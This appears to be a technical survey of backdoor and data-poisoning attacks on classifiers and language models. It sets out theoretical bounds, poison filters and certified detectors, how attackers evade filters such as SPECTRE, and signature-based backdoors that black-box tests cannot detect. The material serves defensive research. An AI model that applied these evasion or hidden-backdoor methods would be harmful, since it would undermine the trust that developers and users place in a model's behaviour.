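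Some classifiers sort numbers into low and high by a single cut-off. If ordinary data come from every part of the number line, only one cut-off fits them, and it also gives every triggered input its true label, so no backdoor is possible. If the data leave a gap between low and high numbers, the cut-off can lie anywhere in the gap without affecting ordinary inputs. A trigger that moves high numbers down into the gap can then make the classifier label them low.

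Manoj and Blum call this slack "memorisation capacity", the largest number of separate groups of inputs that the classifiers can label in every combination without changing their answers on ordinary data. A backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result and adds that a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once. Linear classifiers have spare capacity whenever the data leave some dimensions unused. With enough unused dimensions, even a trigger in a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

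For classifiers with unused features of this kind, Manoj and Blum also prove that a certain number of poisoned examples is enough. Up to a constant factor, the number is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where 1 − ε is the attack success rate and δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether. With d = 10, 90% attack success and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 130. The size of the clean training set does not appear in the formula, so the poison can be a vanishing share of the data. This matches the language-model experiments better than the budget curve does. But the formula also grows with d, while Souly and colleagues needed no more documents for their largest model than for their smallest. There is no contradiction, because the formula gives a number that suffices and fewer may do, but it does not explain why 250 documents were enough.

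Manoj and Blum also show that, under their assumptions, two defences are nearly equivalent. The first is filtering, which means finding and deleting the poisoned examples. The second is robust generalisation, which means learning a classifier that stays correct on new inputs even when someone adds a trigger. If filtering succeeds, the learner can train a robust classifier on the remaining data. Conversely, a robust classifier gives a poisoned example its true label, so the learner can detect the example because the attacker gave it a different label. Under these assumptions, a training method that resists backdoors must therefore also solve the problem of finding the poisoned examples, even if it contains no explicit filter.

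### Guarantees from voting

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size could have changed a given answer. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing one example affects one part and changes at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by m votes, the attacker must make at least m/2 changes to overturn it. The certificate also covers inputs with a trigger, so if models trained on clean data would vote correctly on a stop sign with a sticker, a small enough amount of poison cannot change the result.

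If each model needs n = 500 examples to learn the task, a training set of N = 50,000 can be split into 100 parts, one for each model. If 80 models give the right answer and 20 agree on a wrong one, the right answer leads by 60 votes, and the result withstands up to about 30 changes to the training set. A unanimous vote withstands about 50 changes, or 0.1% of the training set.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that no defence can do much better than voting. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, about N/n changes to a training set of size N are enough to reduce any learner to guessing on that input. In the example this is about 100 changes, so voting would be within a small constant factor of the best possible defence.

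The supporting argument uses total variation distance. Suppose two possible data sources are 1/500 apart by this measure and have different correct answers. A learner needs at least on the order of 500 examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing an average of 1/500 of the examples, which is 100 out of 50,000.

Wang, Levine and Feizi verify the rule in special cases, including a task in which every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. The rule seems too pessimistic when labels are noisy. For example, telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time takes over a thousand tosses for reasonable confidence. Under the rule, an attacker could then defeat any learner by changing a few dozen of 50,000 tosses. But the 51% coin would give about 1,000 more heads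 than tails, so a simple count would withstand hundreds of changes.

The conjecture also treats each test input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that one poisoned set may not be able to cause errors on many inputs at once, so the conjecture can overstate how much an attack lowers overall accuracy. This also matters for backdoors, because the same poisoned set has to work on many inputs containing the trigger.

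If the conjecture holds, a stronger defence requires a learner that needs less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tried this by training the voting models on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote withstood about twice as many changes to the training data. On images of German traffic signs, it withstood more than three times as many.

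### Why the guarantees do not reach large language models

To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a vote needs about 500 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them gives each model 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters. Together the 500 models would have as many parameters as the single 13-billion-parameter model, but each would be far less capable. Voting also works best when there are few possible answers. Two unpoisoned language models rarely write the same paragraph, so there may be no majority.

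The theoretical bounds fail for a different reason, which is that nobody knows the number n of clean examples a language model needs for a particular answer, and the VC dimension of a large network is enormous. Even a VC dimension of one million, which is tiny for a network with 13 billion weights, gives dη = 1.6 when η is 0.00016%, and an error bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Developers of large models therefore have to rely mainly on filters that have no such guarantees. Whether a filter can find 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of this size depends on the traces those documents leave.

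## What traces poisoned examples leave in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for examples that differ from the others with the same label. In the raw data the difference is often too small to find. One altered pixel barely changes a photograph, and photographs of birds already differ in many ways. But a network trained on the poisoned data has to give that pixel great weight, because nothing else explains why some pictures of planes carry the label "bird". Many filters therefore examine how a trained network represents each example.

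### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that later work uses as a standard point of comparison. The defender takes these steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, record its representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it.
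3. Subtract the average representation for that label and find the direction in which the remaining differences have the greatest variance.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned. After doing this for every label, train a new network from scratch on the rest.

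To see why this works, let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and Δ the distance between the average poisoned and the average clean representation. The poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between the two averages. If the clean data vary much less than that in every direction, the direction of greatest variance has to point roughly along this line, and the poisoned examples lie at the far end of it. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if

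Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction. Separation here means that some cut-off score exists with less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it.

For ε = 0.05, the condition requires a distance of √120, or about 11σ. For ε = 0.0001 it requires about 245σ.

These distances are enough for a guarantee, but poison that falls short of them can still be easy to find. The proof has to hold for every distribution with the given variance, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the reported averages and variances for two attacks imply distances of about 4σ and 5.6σ, assuming 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. The condition requires 8.1σ at that share, yet the filter never left more than 7 of the 500 poisoned images in any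 run of this size. With 250 poisoned images, the worst run left 57, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data.

For a finite training set, the guarantee also requires n, the number of examples with the label, to be on the order of d·ln(n)/ε, where d is the length of the representation. With 4,096 numbers per image and ε = 0.05, that is about a million images per label, ignoring constant factors, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per label. The theorem explains why the filter can work, but its successes and failures on real images are experimental findings. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned data with no visible triggers or wrong labels. The filter flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, and for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images.

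### When a planted direction becomes visible

Random matrix theory gives a sharper threshold for the third step. Suppose the data are n lists of d numbers with a variance of 1 in every direction, except for one planted direction with some added variance. In a finite sample, chance makes some directions look more variable than others. As *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains, when n and d are both large, the direction of greatest variance in the sample reveals something about the planted direction only if the added variance exceeds

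√(d/n).

Below this threshold, known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, the two directions are almost perpendicular, so the filter ranks the examples along a direction almost unrelated to the poison.

Since poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ², the threshold can be converted into a distance. The table assumes that each representation has 4,096 numbers and that clean data vary equally in all directions. Its last row treats Souly and colleagues' largest corpus as a single class of documents as long as the poisoned ones.

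| Poisoned examples | Distance that guarantees separation | Distance at which the top direction begins to reveal the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in 5,000 | 11σ | 4.4σ |
| 100 in 1 million | 245σ | 25σ |
| 250 in 155 million | 1,900σ | 56σ |

If the number of poisoned examples stays the same as the training set grows, the distance in the middle column grows with the square root of n, and the distance in the last column with its fourth root. The poison becomes harder to find by this method because the variance it adds shrinks as 1/n, faster than the threshold. More data would make a planted direction of fixed strength easier to find, and *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the transition disappears when d/n approaches zero.

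Other methods may still find the poison. According to *Sparse PCA*, no test can reliably detect a planted direction below the threshold if that direction is completely random. But this result concerns data with a little extra Gaussian spread along the planted direction, whereas poisoned examples form a small cluster far from the rest. In the idealised setting of the table, an example 25σ from the average has a noticeably longer representation than almost any clean example, and one at 56σ is unmistakably longer, so a filter that measured only length would catch both. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) studies another exception, in which the planted direction involves only a few of the d numbers and a test can use that.

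Real representations are less tidy. When Tran and colleagues compared the lengths of clean and poisoned representations, the two groups overlapped substantially.

### SPECTRE

Clean data also vary far more in some directions than in others. The direction of greatest variance may reflect the difference between birds in flight and birds on branches, while the poison stands out in a direction where clean images hardly differ. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this mismatch was common and made the earlier filter fail against most of the attacks they tried.

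To fix this, they estimate how the clean data vary and then rescale the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction. An ordinary estimate would include the poison and partly cancel the effect of rescaling, so they use a robust estimator, which stays accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. They then score each example by combining the length of its representation with its position along the most variable directions, because length works better when the poison is spread over several directions and position works better when it lies along one.

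In one attack, Hayase and colleagues altered a single pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. With 250 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean deer, the attack success rate was 89%. Filtering the data with the older spectral-signature method reduced it only to 88%, while SPECTRE reduced it to 0.1%. With 125 poisoned images, the older filter raised the success rate from 63% to 83% because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones. The researchers also tested whether every part of SPECTRE was necessary. In the attack with 250 poisoned images, the full procedure caught 249 of them, compared with 203 when an ordinary estimate replaced the robust one and 131 without rescaling.

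The theory behind the robust estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, which would be billions when d, the length of the representation, is 4,096. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to at most about a hundred dimensions. The right number of dimensions depends on the attack. Always using 20 missed all the poison in at least one case, while choosing the number automatically caught at least 87% in every case. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later justified this kind of filter theoretically in a simplified setting.

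SPECTRE has done less well in tests by other researchers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on poison placed in a small synthetic training set that replaces a much larger one. SPECTRE detected the poison in a collection of house-number images, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on another image collection, STL10.

### Poison that mixes with clean data

Both filters rely on a trained network representing poisoned and clean examples differently. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for six existing attacks, each with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every case. They then asked whether an attacker who controls only the data could prevent this separation.

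The trigger alone determines the label of a poisoned example, so the network learns an unusually strong response to it, which separates its representations of poisoned examples from those of clean ones. Qi and colleagues weakened this link by including some triggered images with their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, so its representations of poisoned images are more like those of clean ones. To recover some of the attack success lost this way, they also used weaker and more varied triggers in training than at test time.

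SPECTRE removed only 6.9% of the mislabelled images in the version of this attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, and none in the version that uses small patches. The blended version succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blending attack. The patch version succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary patch attack. In both cases, clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's.

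For the blended version, they also varied the number of correctly labelled images while keeping the 150 mislabelled ones:

| Correctly labelled images with trigger | Attack success, no filter | Mislabelled images SPECTRE removed | Attack success after filter and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
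| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Getting past SPECTRE lowers the attack's success rate by about 12 to 15 percentage points and requires at least twice as many triggered images. Using less poison isn't enough on its own to evade the filter. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary blended attack from 150 images to 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images. Using too much poison also fails, because with 1,000 mislabelled images the network still learned a strong response to the trigger and the filters began to work again.

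Qi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could still detect a difference between poisoned and clean images when it was told which were which, and they do not claim that their poison is undetectable. A real defender has no such labels, but a better filter might not need them. Qi and colleagues report that attackers who also control the training process have already removed the difference completely, but leave open whether attackers can do so by poisoning the data alone.

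### Examples near the class boundary

Most attacks pick the examples to poison at random. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes the poison easier to detect. Most randomly chosen images lie near the centre of their true class. The closer an image was to that centre in a clean network, the further it lay from the target class once it carried the trigger and the wrong label. Images that a clean network cannot confidently place in either the true class or the target class end up closer to the target class when poisoned, and look less like outliers.

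He and colleagues support this with a model of two classes, each spread evenly over a disc, and a single poisoned point. The point is less of an outlier if it starts near the boundary between the classes, but it also contributes less to the backdoor because it hardly moves the boundary. A poisoned point deep inside its original class forces the boundary to move a long way, so many triggered inputs are misclassified. The attacker also needs clean training data and a substitute network to find suitable examples, which may be few.

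Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, draw a different conclusion about the same region. Few training examples lie between two classes, so they argue that a handful of mislabelled ones there can change how the network classifies the whole region while barely affecting ordinary inputs. In their measurements, a mislabelled example there changed the network's weights about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class. When they combined such examples with a trigger optimised on a substitute network, they report that the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, with at most 0.01% of the training data poisoned and less than half a percentage point of clean accuracy lost.

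In a training set of 50,000 images, 0.01% is five images. If all five joined a class of 5,000, the condition of Tran and colleagues would require a distance of about 77σ. The small number of poisoned images probably hinders a filter more than their position near the boundary does. But Feng and colleagues' comparison rates how well each attack resists the detection of triggered inputs in use and the repair of the finished model, not the filtering of the training set. Their results also do not contradict the geometry of He and colleagues' model, because an optimised trigger can produce much of the effect that the position of the poisoned examples does not.

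### Backdoors and natural features

Attackers can also use triggers that look like ordinary content. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify other images as cats once someone added a hat. An honest collector who happened to photograph many cats in hats could have produced similar data, so no test of the data alone can determine whether an attack took place.

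An attacker may not need to change the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet already predict "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball appears in an unrelated picture, so the ball can act as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoors cannot be detected without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

This argument rests on examples, and it does not show that every trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Hundreds of stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit" would look strange to anyone who knows what a stop sign is, but that knowledge is itself an assumption about clean data. SPECTRE assumes that the representations of poisoned and clean examples separate, and the attack of Qi and colleagues violates that assumption. Some other defences assume a small trigger, and a hat is too large to fit that assumption. Even Manoj and Blum's near-equivalence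 between filtering and robust learning depends on assumptions about the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any property that an example either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average performance on examples with the feature, judged by their training labels, when k other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

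s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. The assumption is that the trigger has a greater strength than any other feature shared by the same number of examples, with both measured at the number that a random part of the training set, usually half, would contain.

The argument for expecting the backdoor trigger to be the strongest feature in the training data is that poisoned examples create a new rule, so each must contribute a lot to it on average. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so the defender would have just as much reason to worry about it.

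Weak triggers should be the hardest to detect. According to Seddik and Seddik's budget curve, a trigger half as strong needs sixteen times as many poisoned examples when the network learns its features. Each poisoned example then contributes a sixteenth as much on average, and a rare but informative natural feature could contribute more per example.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their assumption on eight attacks against CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each training example affects the result for every other. Poisoned examples strongly support one another, so the filter looks for groups whose members support one another most and deletes the 10% of examples that most often belong to these groups. The table gives accuracy on triggered images for four of the attacks. Low accuracy means the backdoor works. Without a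 filter, accuracy on clean images was about 87%.

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 20% | 31% | 20% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison, weaker effect | 50% | 78% | 45% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poison | 76% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 10% poison, weaker method | 52% | 72% | 52% | 85% |

The assumption appeared to hold even for the last two attacks, which are weak. In the last one, many poisoned examples had a modest effect, which is close to the case where the budget curve predicts trouble. However, Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption by using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned, and showed only that the trigger affects poisoned examples much more than clean ones. They did not compare the trigger with every natural feature, and none of the eight attacks used a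 natural object, such as a hat, as the trigger.

The assumption failed for a strong attack in which 5% of the training examples were poisoned and given wrong labels. Half of the training set already contained enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several sample sizes.

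SPECTRE barely helped in these tests, although it removed nearly all the poison from ordinary attacks in experiments by Hayase and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. The three groups used different networks and attacks, so a filter's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. The strongest-feature filter was more consistent in these tests, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points and required training 100,000 networks, which would be infeasible with a large language model.

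## What testing a finished model by its answers can and cannot show

A customer who receives a finished model without its training data has nothing to filter, but can still submit inputs and check the answers. If a share p of the inputs that the customer might pick carry the trigger, N independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If each random test has a probability p of containing the trigger, about 3/p tests reduce the chance of never hitting it to 5%. For example, if a network answers "cat" whenever a picture contains a hat, and one test photograph in a hundred shows a hat, the chance that no test photograph shows a hat is 4.9% after 300 tests and 0.7% after 500. The customer may still overlook the backdoor when a test triggers it. A network with 90% accuracy makes about 50 mistakes on 500 photographs, and the customer would have to notice that about five of them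 involve hats.

Random testing is practically useless against other backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one that divides the numbers in an input into n groups and counts how many in each group are not negative. The input triggers the backdoor if the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret list of n bits. Someone who knows the list can make any input a trigger by changing the sign of at most one number per group, but an input chosen without knowing the list has only a 2^(−n) chance of being one. With n = 128, a tester who tried a billion inputs per second for 14 billion years would have about one chance in 770 billion of finding a trigger. Using earlier answers to choose each test hardly helps, because each miss rules out only one of the 2^128 possible lists.

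The share p depends on where the test inputs come from. It was zero for the customer in the stop-sign experiment, whose validation images contained no Post-its. The word "SUDO" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, but a tester who tried a list of 100,000 words and computer commands would probably find it. The gibberish that follows is easy to recognise.

### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

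Random tests check only for wrong answers. A detector could also use the model's weights or compare the model with fresh clean data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines how well any such detector can do if it must work against every attacker.

In their definition, a fair coin decides whether the N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀ or from the mixture

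P₁ = (1 − γ)P₀ + γP_b,

where P_b is the distribution of poisoned examples and γ is the poison fraction of the whole training set. A standard algorithm then trains a model on the examples. The detector receives the weights and some additional clean examples, and guesses how the coin fell. It counts as an α-error detector if it guesses wrong with a probability of at most α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b. A random guess has α = ½.

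If the attacker could make P_b arbitrarily close to P₀, even a detector that knew both distributions would do no better than guessing. Pichler and colleagues therefore require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them. With β = 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could tell which one a single example came from with at least 99.95% accuracy.

Even this leaves the detector helpless if there are too many possible examples. Let |X| be the number of different examples that could occur, which they call the alphabet size, and let B be β|X| rounded down. When B is larger than N, every detector has

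α ≥ ½ · exp(−N² / (B − N)).

The bound approaches ½ as the alphabet grows. It holds even for a detector given the training data and the exact P₀, so it also holds for one given only the weights and some clean examples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that all |X| examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks B of them at random and draws all the poison from this list. Without the list, a detector can only look for repeated examples, and repeats are rare until N approaches the square root of B.

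Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum number of training examples a detector would need for a 10% error with β = 0.001. The minimum is about 59 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, about 230,000 for a table of heart-disease patients, and about 10^942 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it is about 10^3697.

The figures for images come from a very unfavourable case, in which every possible arrangement of pixels is equally likely and nearly all of them look like static. They don't apply to a detector that uses any knowledge of what photographs look like. The poison in the proof also wouldn't create a backdoor in the usual sense, since it is a random selection of ordinary examples with no trigger. The definition depends only on whether the training data came from a different distribution, not on whether the model reacts to anything.

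A small example in the same paper does include a working attack, on data made up of two classes of points in a plane. The detector combines each point's label with its position along one fixed direction and checks whether the resulting values have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can relabel points and shift them so that this distribution stays the same. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the boundary between the classes moved, but the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of tampering. A detector that used another direction might have caught this attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to that direction.

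With a small alphabet, detection is possible. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs and raises an alarm if the frequencies are too far from P₀. Pichler and colleagues prove that this achieves an error of α whenever

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

With ten possible examples and a poison fraction of 10%, about 26,500 training examples are enough for a 10% error. With a hundred possible examples, the formula gives 3.8 million. This detector needs the training data and exact knowledge of P₀, so the result does not help a customer who has only the model.

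Backdoor detection is also related to out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether data come from the same source as a reference sample. For a detector that knows both the clean distribution P₀ and the poisoned distribution P_b, the total variation distance between whole clean and whole poisoned training sets determines the lowest possible error. A detector that has only the training data and enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to this error, for all permitted pairs of P₀ and P_b at once, if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for those pairs. When it is learnable, a defender can do almost as well without knowing the attack. But learnability depends on which pairs are permitted, and restricting them requires an assumption about the data or the attacker.

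Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attack or the clean data, and they accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios. Their theorem does not establish how much a defender must assume, or whether the right assumptions would be enough. A defender with black-box access can fail to detect a backdoor even when they know the attacker's entire method.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

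A digital signature scheme has three procedures. The first generates a secret key and a matching public key. The second uses the secret key to compute a signature σ for a message m. The third, Verify, uses the public key to accept or reject any message-signature pair.

The definition of security assumes a forger who has the public key and can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient forger can then produce a new message-signature pair that Verify accepts, except with negligible probability, by the same standard as for computational indistinguishability. A second valid signature on an already signed message counts as new. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions.

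Goldwasser and colleagues use such a scheme to add a backdoor to any model h. They treat the input as a string of bits with three parts. The last n bits are a possible signature σ, one bit y encodes the answer that the attacker wants, and w is everything else. The backdoored model h′ computes

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y),

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

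To trigger the backdoor on an input, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) with the secret key and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. In the paper's example of a bank that buys a model for loan decisions, the changes could be confined to the last digits of the requested amount. The method works on every input and can produce either answer, so its attack success rate is 100%. Poisoning could not reach that rate in Seddik and Seddik's model.

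The proof of undetectability shows that any tester able to distinguish the backdoored model h′ from the original model h could be used to forge signatures. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so a tester with black-box access gets identical answers from both until it submits a validly signed input. Its probabilities of flagging h′ and h therefore differ by at most the probability that it ever submits such an input.

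A forger who has h and the public key, but not the secret key, can build h′. The forger runs the tester on h′ and applies Verify to every input the tester submits. If any input contains a valid signature, the forger has a forgery. Because no efficient forger succeeds with more than negligible probability, no efficient tester can tell h from h′ much better than chance. For example, a tester that was right 51% of the time would produce a forgery in at least 2% of its runs on h′.

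A tester with white-box access, including the public key and all the weights, would still have to forge a digital signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which is why the backdoor is unelicitable.

Clean accuracy stays almost the same for a similar reason. If ordinary inputs carried valid signatures noticeably often, a forger could collect ordinary inputs until one passed. The change in accuracy is therefore negligible for each class as well as on average, unlike in Seddik and Seddik's model of poisoning.

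### Why old triggered inputs do not help to make new ones

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two observers. Both have the full model, but only one can also request triggered versions of inputs of its choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if those requests give no more than a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of similar inputs with different answers. The definition does not require that such pairs be impossible to find, because even a network without a backdoor may have natural adversarial examples, inputs on which a slight change alters the answer.

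The printed definition for classifiers has a gap. It requires the second input of the new pair to differ from every triggered input the observer received, but does not require this of the first. An observer could therefore win by presenting a triggered input and its original in reverse order. Requiring both inputs to be new closes the gap.

With that correction, the proof is short. Any valid signature in the observer's new pair would be a forgery, so both inputs must be unsigned, and their different answers come from h itself. Access to real triggered inputs doesn't help the observer find such a pair, because an observer without them could generate its own keys, put its own public key into the model and make its own triggered inputs instead.

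Anyone who opens a model with the odd-and-even backdoor can read the secret list, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work out the list. But the backdoor's protection against black-box testers needs no unproven assumption, while the signature backdoor depends on the assumption that unforgeable signatures exist.

### What a defender sees inside the model

Anyone with white-box access can detect the backdoor in the plain signature construction, because the signature check sits undisguised beside the original network h, and honest training would not add one. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore close to 1, even though no efficient tester can tell them apart by their answers. The defender can also remove the check and keep h, which still works as before.

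An attacker could try to make the signature check less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can verify certain signatures, so adding the check to a deeper network need not add layers. They don't prove that someone reading the weights would miss the check. Their constructions that hide a backdoor from white-box defenders are replicable, and they leave open whether a natural training procedure allows a backdoor that is both hidden from those defenders and non-replicable.

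In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) apply the signature construction to image classifiers. They hide the message and signature in the picture and pass them to a separate verifier, which can replace the network's answer. The classifier keeps its original weights, so its ordinary performance is unaffected.

These triggers are fragile. Changing a single bit of a signature normally makes it invalid, so blurring or compressing the picture would usually keep the backdoor from activating. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trigger tolerate noise with error-correcting codes, which can restore a message after some of its bits have changed.

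### Triggers that a test is guaranteed to catch

When a trigger tolerates noise, a tester can also use that tolerance to look for it. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses this to build a detector with a guarantee. The tester has the model and a small set of clean examples, but no training data or triggered inputs.

The detector takes one input from each of the K classes, makes 1,024 copies of each with random Gaussian noise added, and records how often the model gives each answer. It averages each answer's frequency over the K inputs and keeps the largest average, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability. With four classes and moderate noise, a model without a backdoor assigns most noisy copies to the class of the original input, so the value is close to 25%. Suppose a backdoored model assigns 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes to the target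 class, along with all copies from the target class itself. The value is then (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 55%.

To decide which values are suspicious, the defender trains honest "shadow" models on the clean examples and compares their values with that of the model under inspection. In one setting with 100 shadow models, the detector discards the 20 highest values as outliers and tests at the 5% level. It raises an alarm if the inspected model's value is higher than those of at least 76 shadow models.

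The guarantee comes from a fact about Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that the model gives the target answer to at least a share π of the noisy copies of every triggered input. If the trigger moves an input by a distance of at most Δ, the model must also give the target answer to at least a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

of the noisy copies of the original input, where Φ is the bell-curve probability from the budget curve. With π = 95% and Δ = σ, that share is 74%. The original input does not carry the trigger, but its noisy copies overlap with those of the triggered input.

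If s is the value above which the detector raises an alarm, it is certain to catch every backdoor with

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

For s = 0.4, this covers triggers up to 1.9σ long if π = 95%, but only up to 0.5σ if π = 60%. Small triggers that work reliably under noise are therefore the easiest to rule out, even though small triggers are harder for a person to see. The absence of an alarm rules out only backdoors that satisfy the inequality, and since the defender does not know π or Δ, it does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

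A detector that always raised an alarm would catch every backdoor, so the guarantee needs a limit on false alarms. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, which cannot reveal false alarms. Xiang and colleagues prove a limit by assuming that shadow models, which have less training data, tend to have higher values than full-sized models without backdoors. With many shadow models, the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% plus 95% of the share of shadow models discarded as outliers. Discarding 20% gives a limit of 24%, which is high for a customer who inspects many models.

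In their main experiment, they planted 50 backdoors for each of four image collections, using random patterns with a length of at most 0.75. They kept only attacks with at least 90% success and at most a 2% loss of clean accuracy. In the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on German traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet, which has many more classes. The detector actually caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of them, respectively, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%.

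More familiar triggers gave less even results. The table shows the share of 20 backdoored models that the detector caught, with the share covered by the guarantee in brackets, when it discarded 20% of the shadow models:

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
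| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| None (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A square covers few pixels but changes them a great deal, so Δ is large and the guarantee often does not apply. The method also assumes a single trigger with a single target class. It does not catch WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly and in a different way, because that trigger does not survive noise. Xiang and colleagues could therefore disable WaNet by adding noise to each input many times and taking a majority vote of the model's answers. They hope that detection and noise-based defences will together cover all attacks, since noise would disable any backdoor too weak to detect.

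Signature backdoors show how an attacker could escape both. Adding noise to an ordinary input has at most a negligible probability of producing a valid signature, because otherwise it would be a way to forge one. If that probability is 2^(−100) and the trigger works on 90% of noisy copies, the inequality for Gaussian noise implies that the trigger must be at least about 13σ long. Such a trigger could survive a vote over noisy copies without affecting the answers around ordinary inputs, but a person or another filter might notice the larger change to the input.

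### Hardness in the worst case

*Attack of the Tails* (2020), a study of backdoors in models that many devices train together, considers a defender who has the correct labelling function g and wants to know whether a network f differs from it on any input whose n numbers all lie between 0 and 1. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

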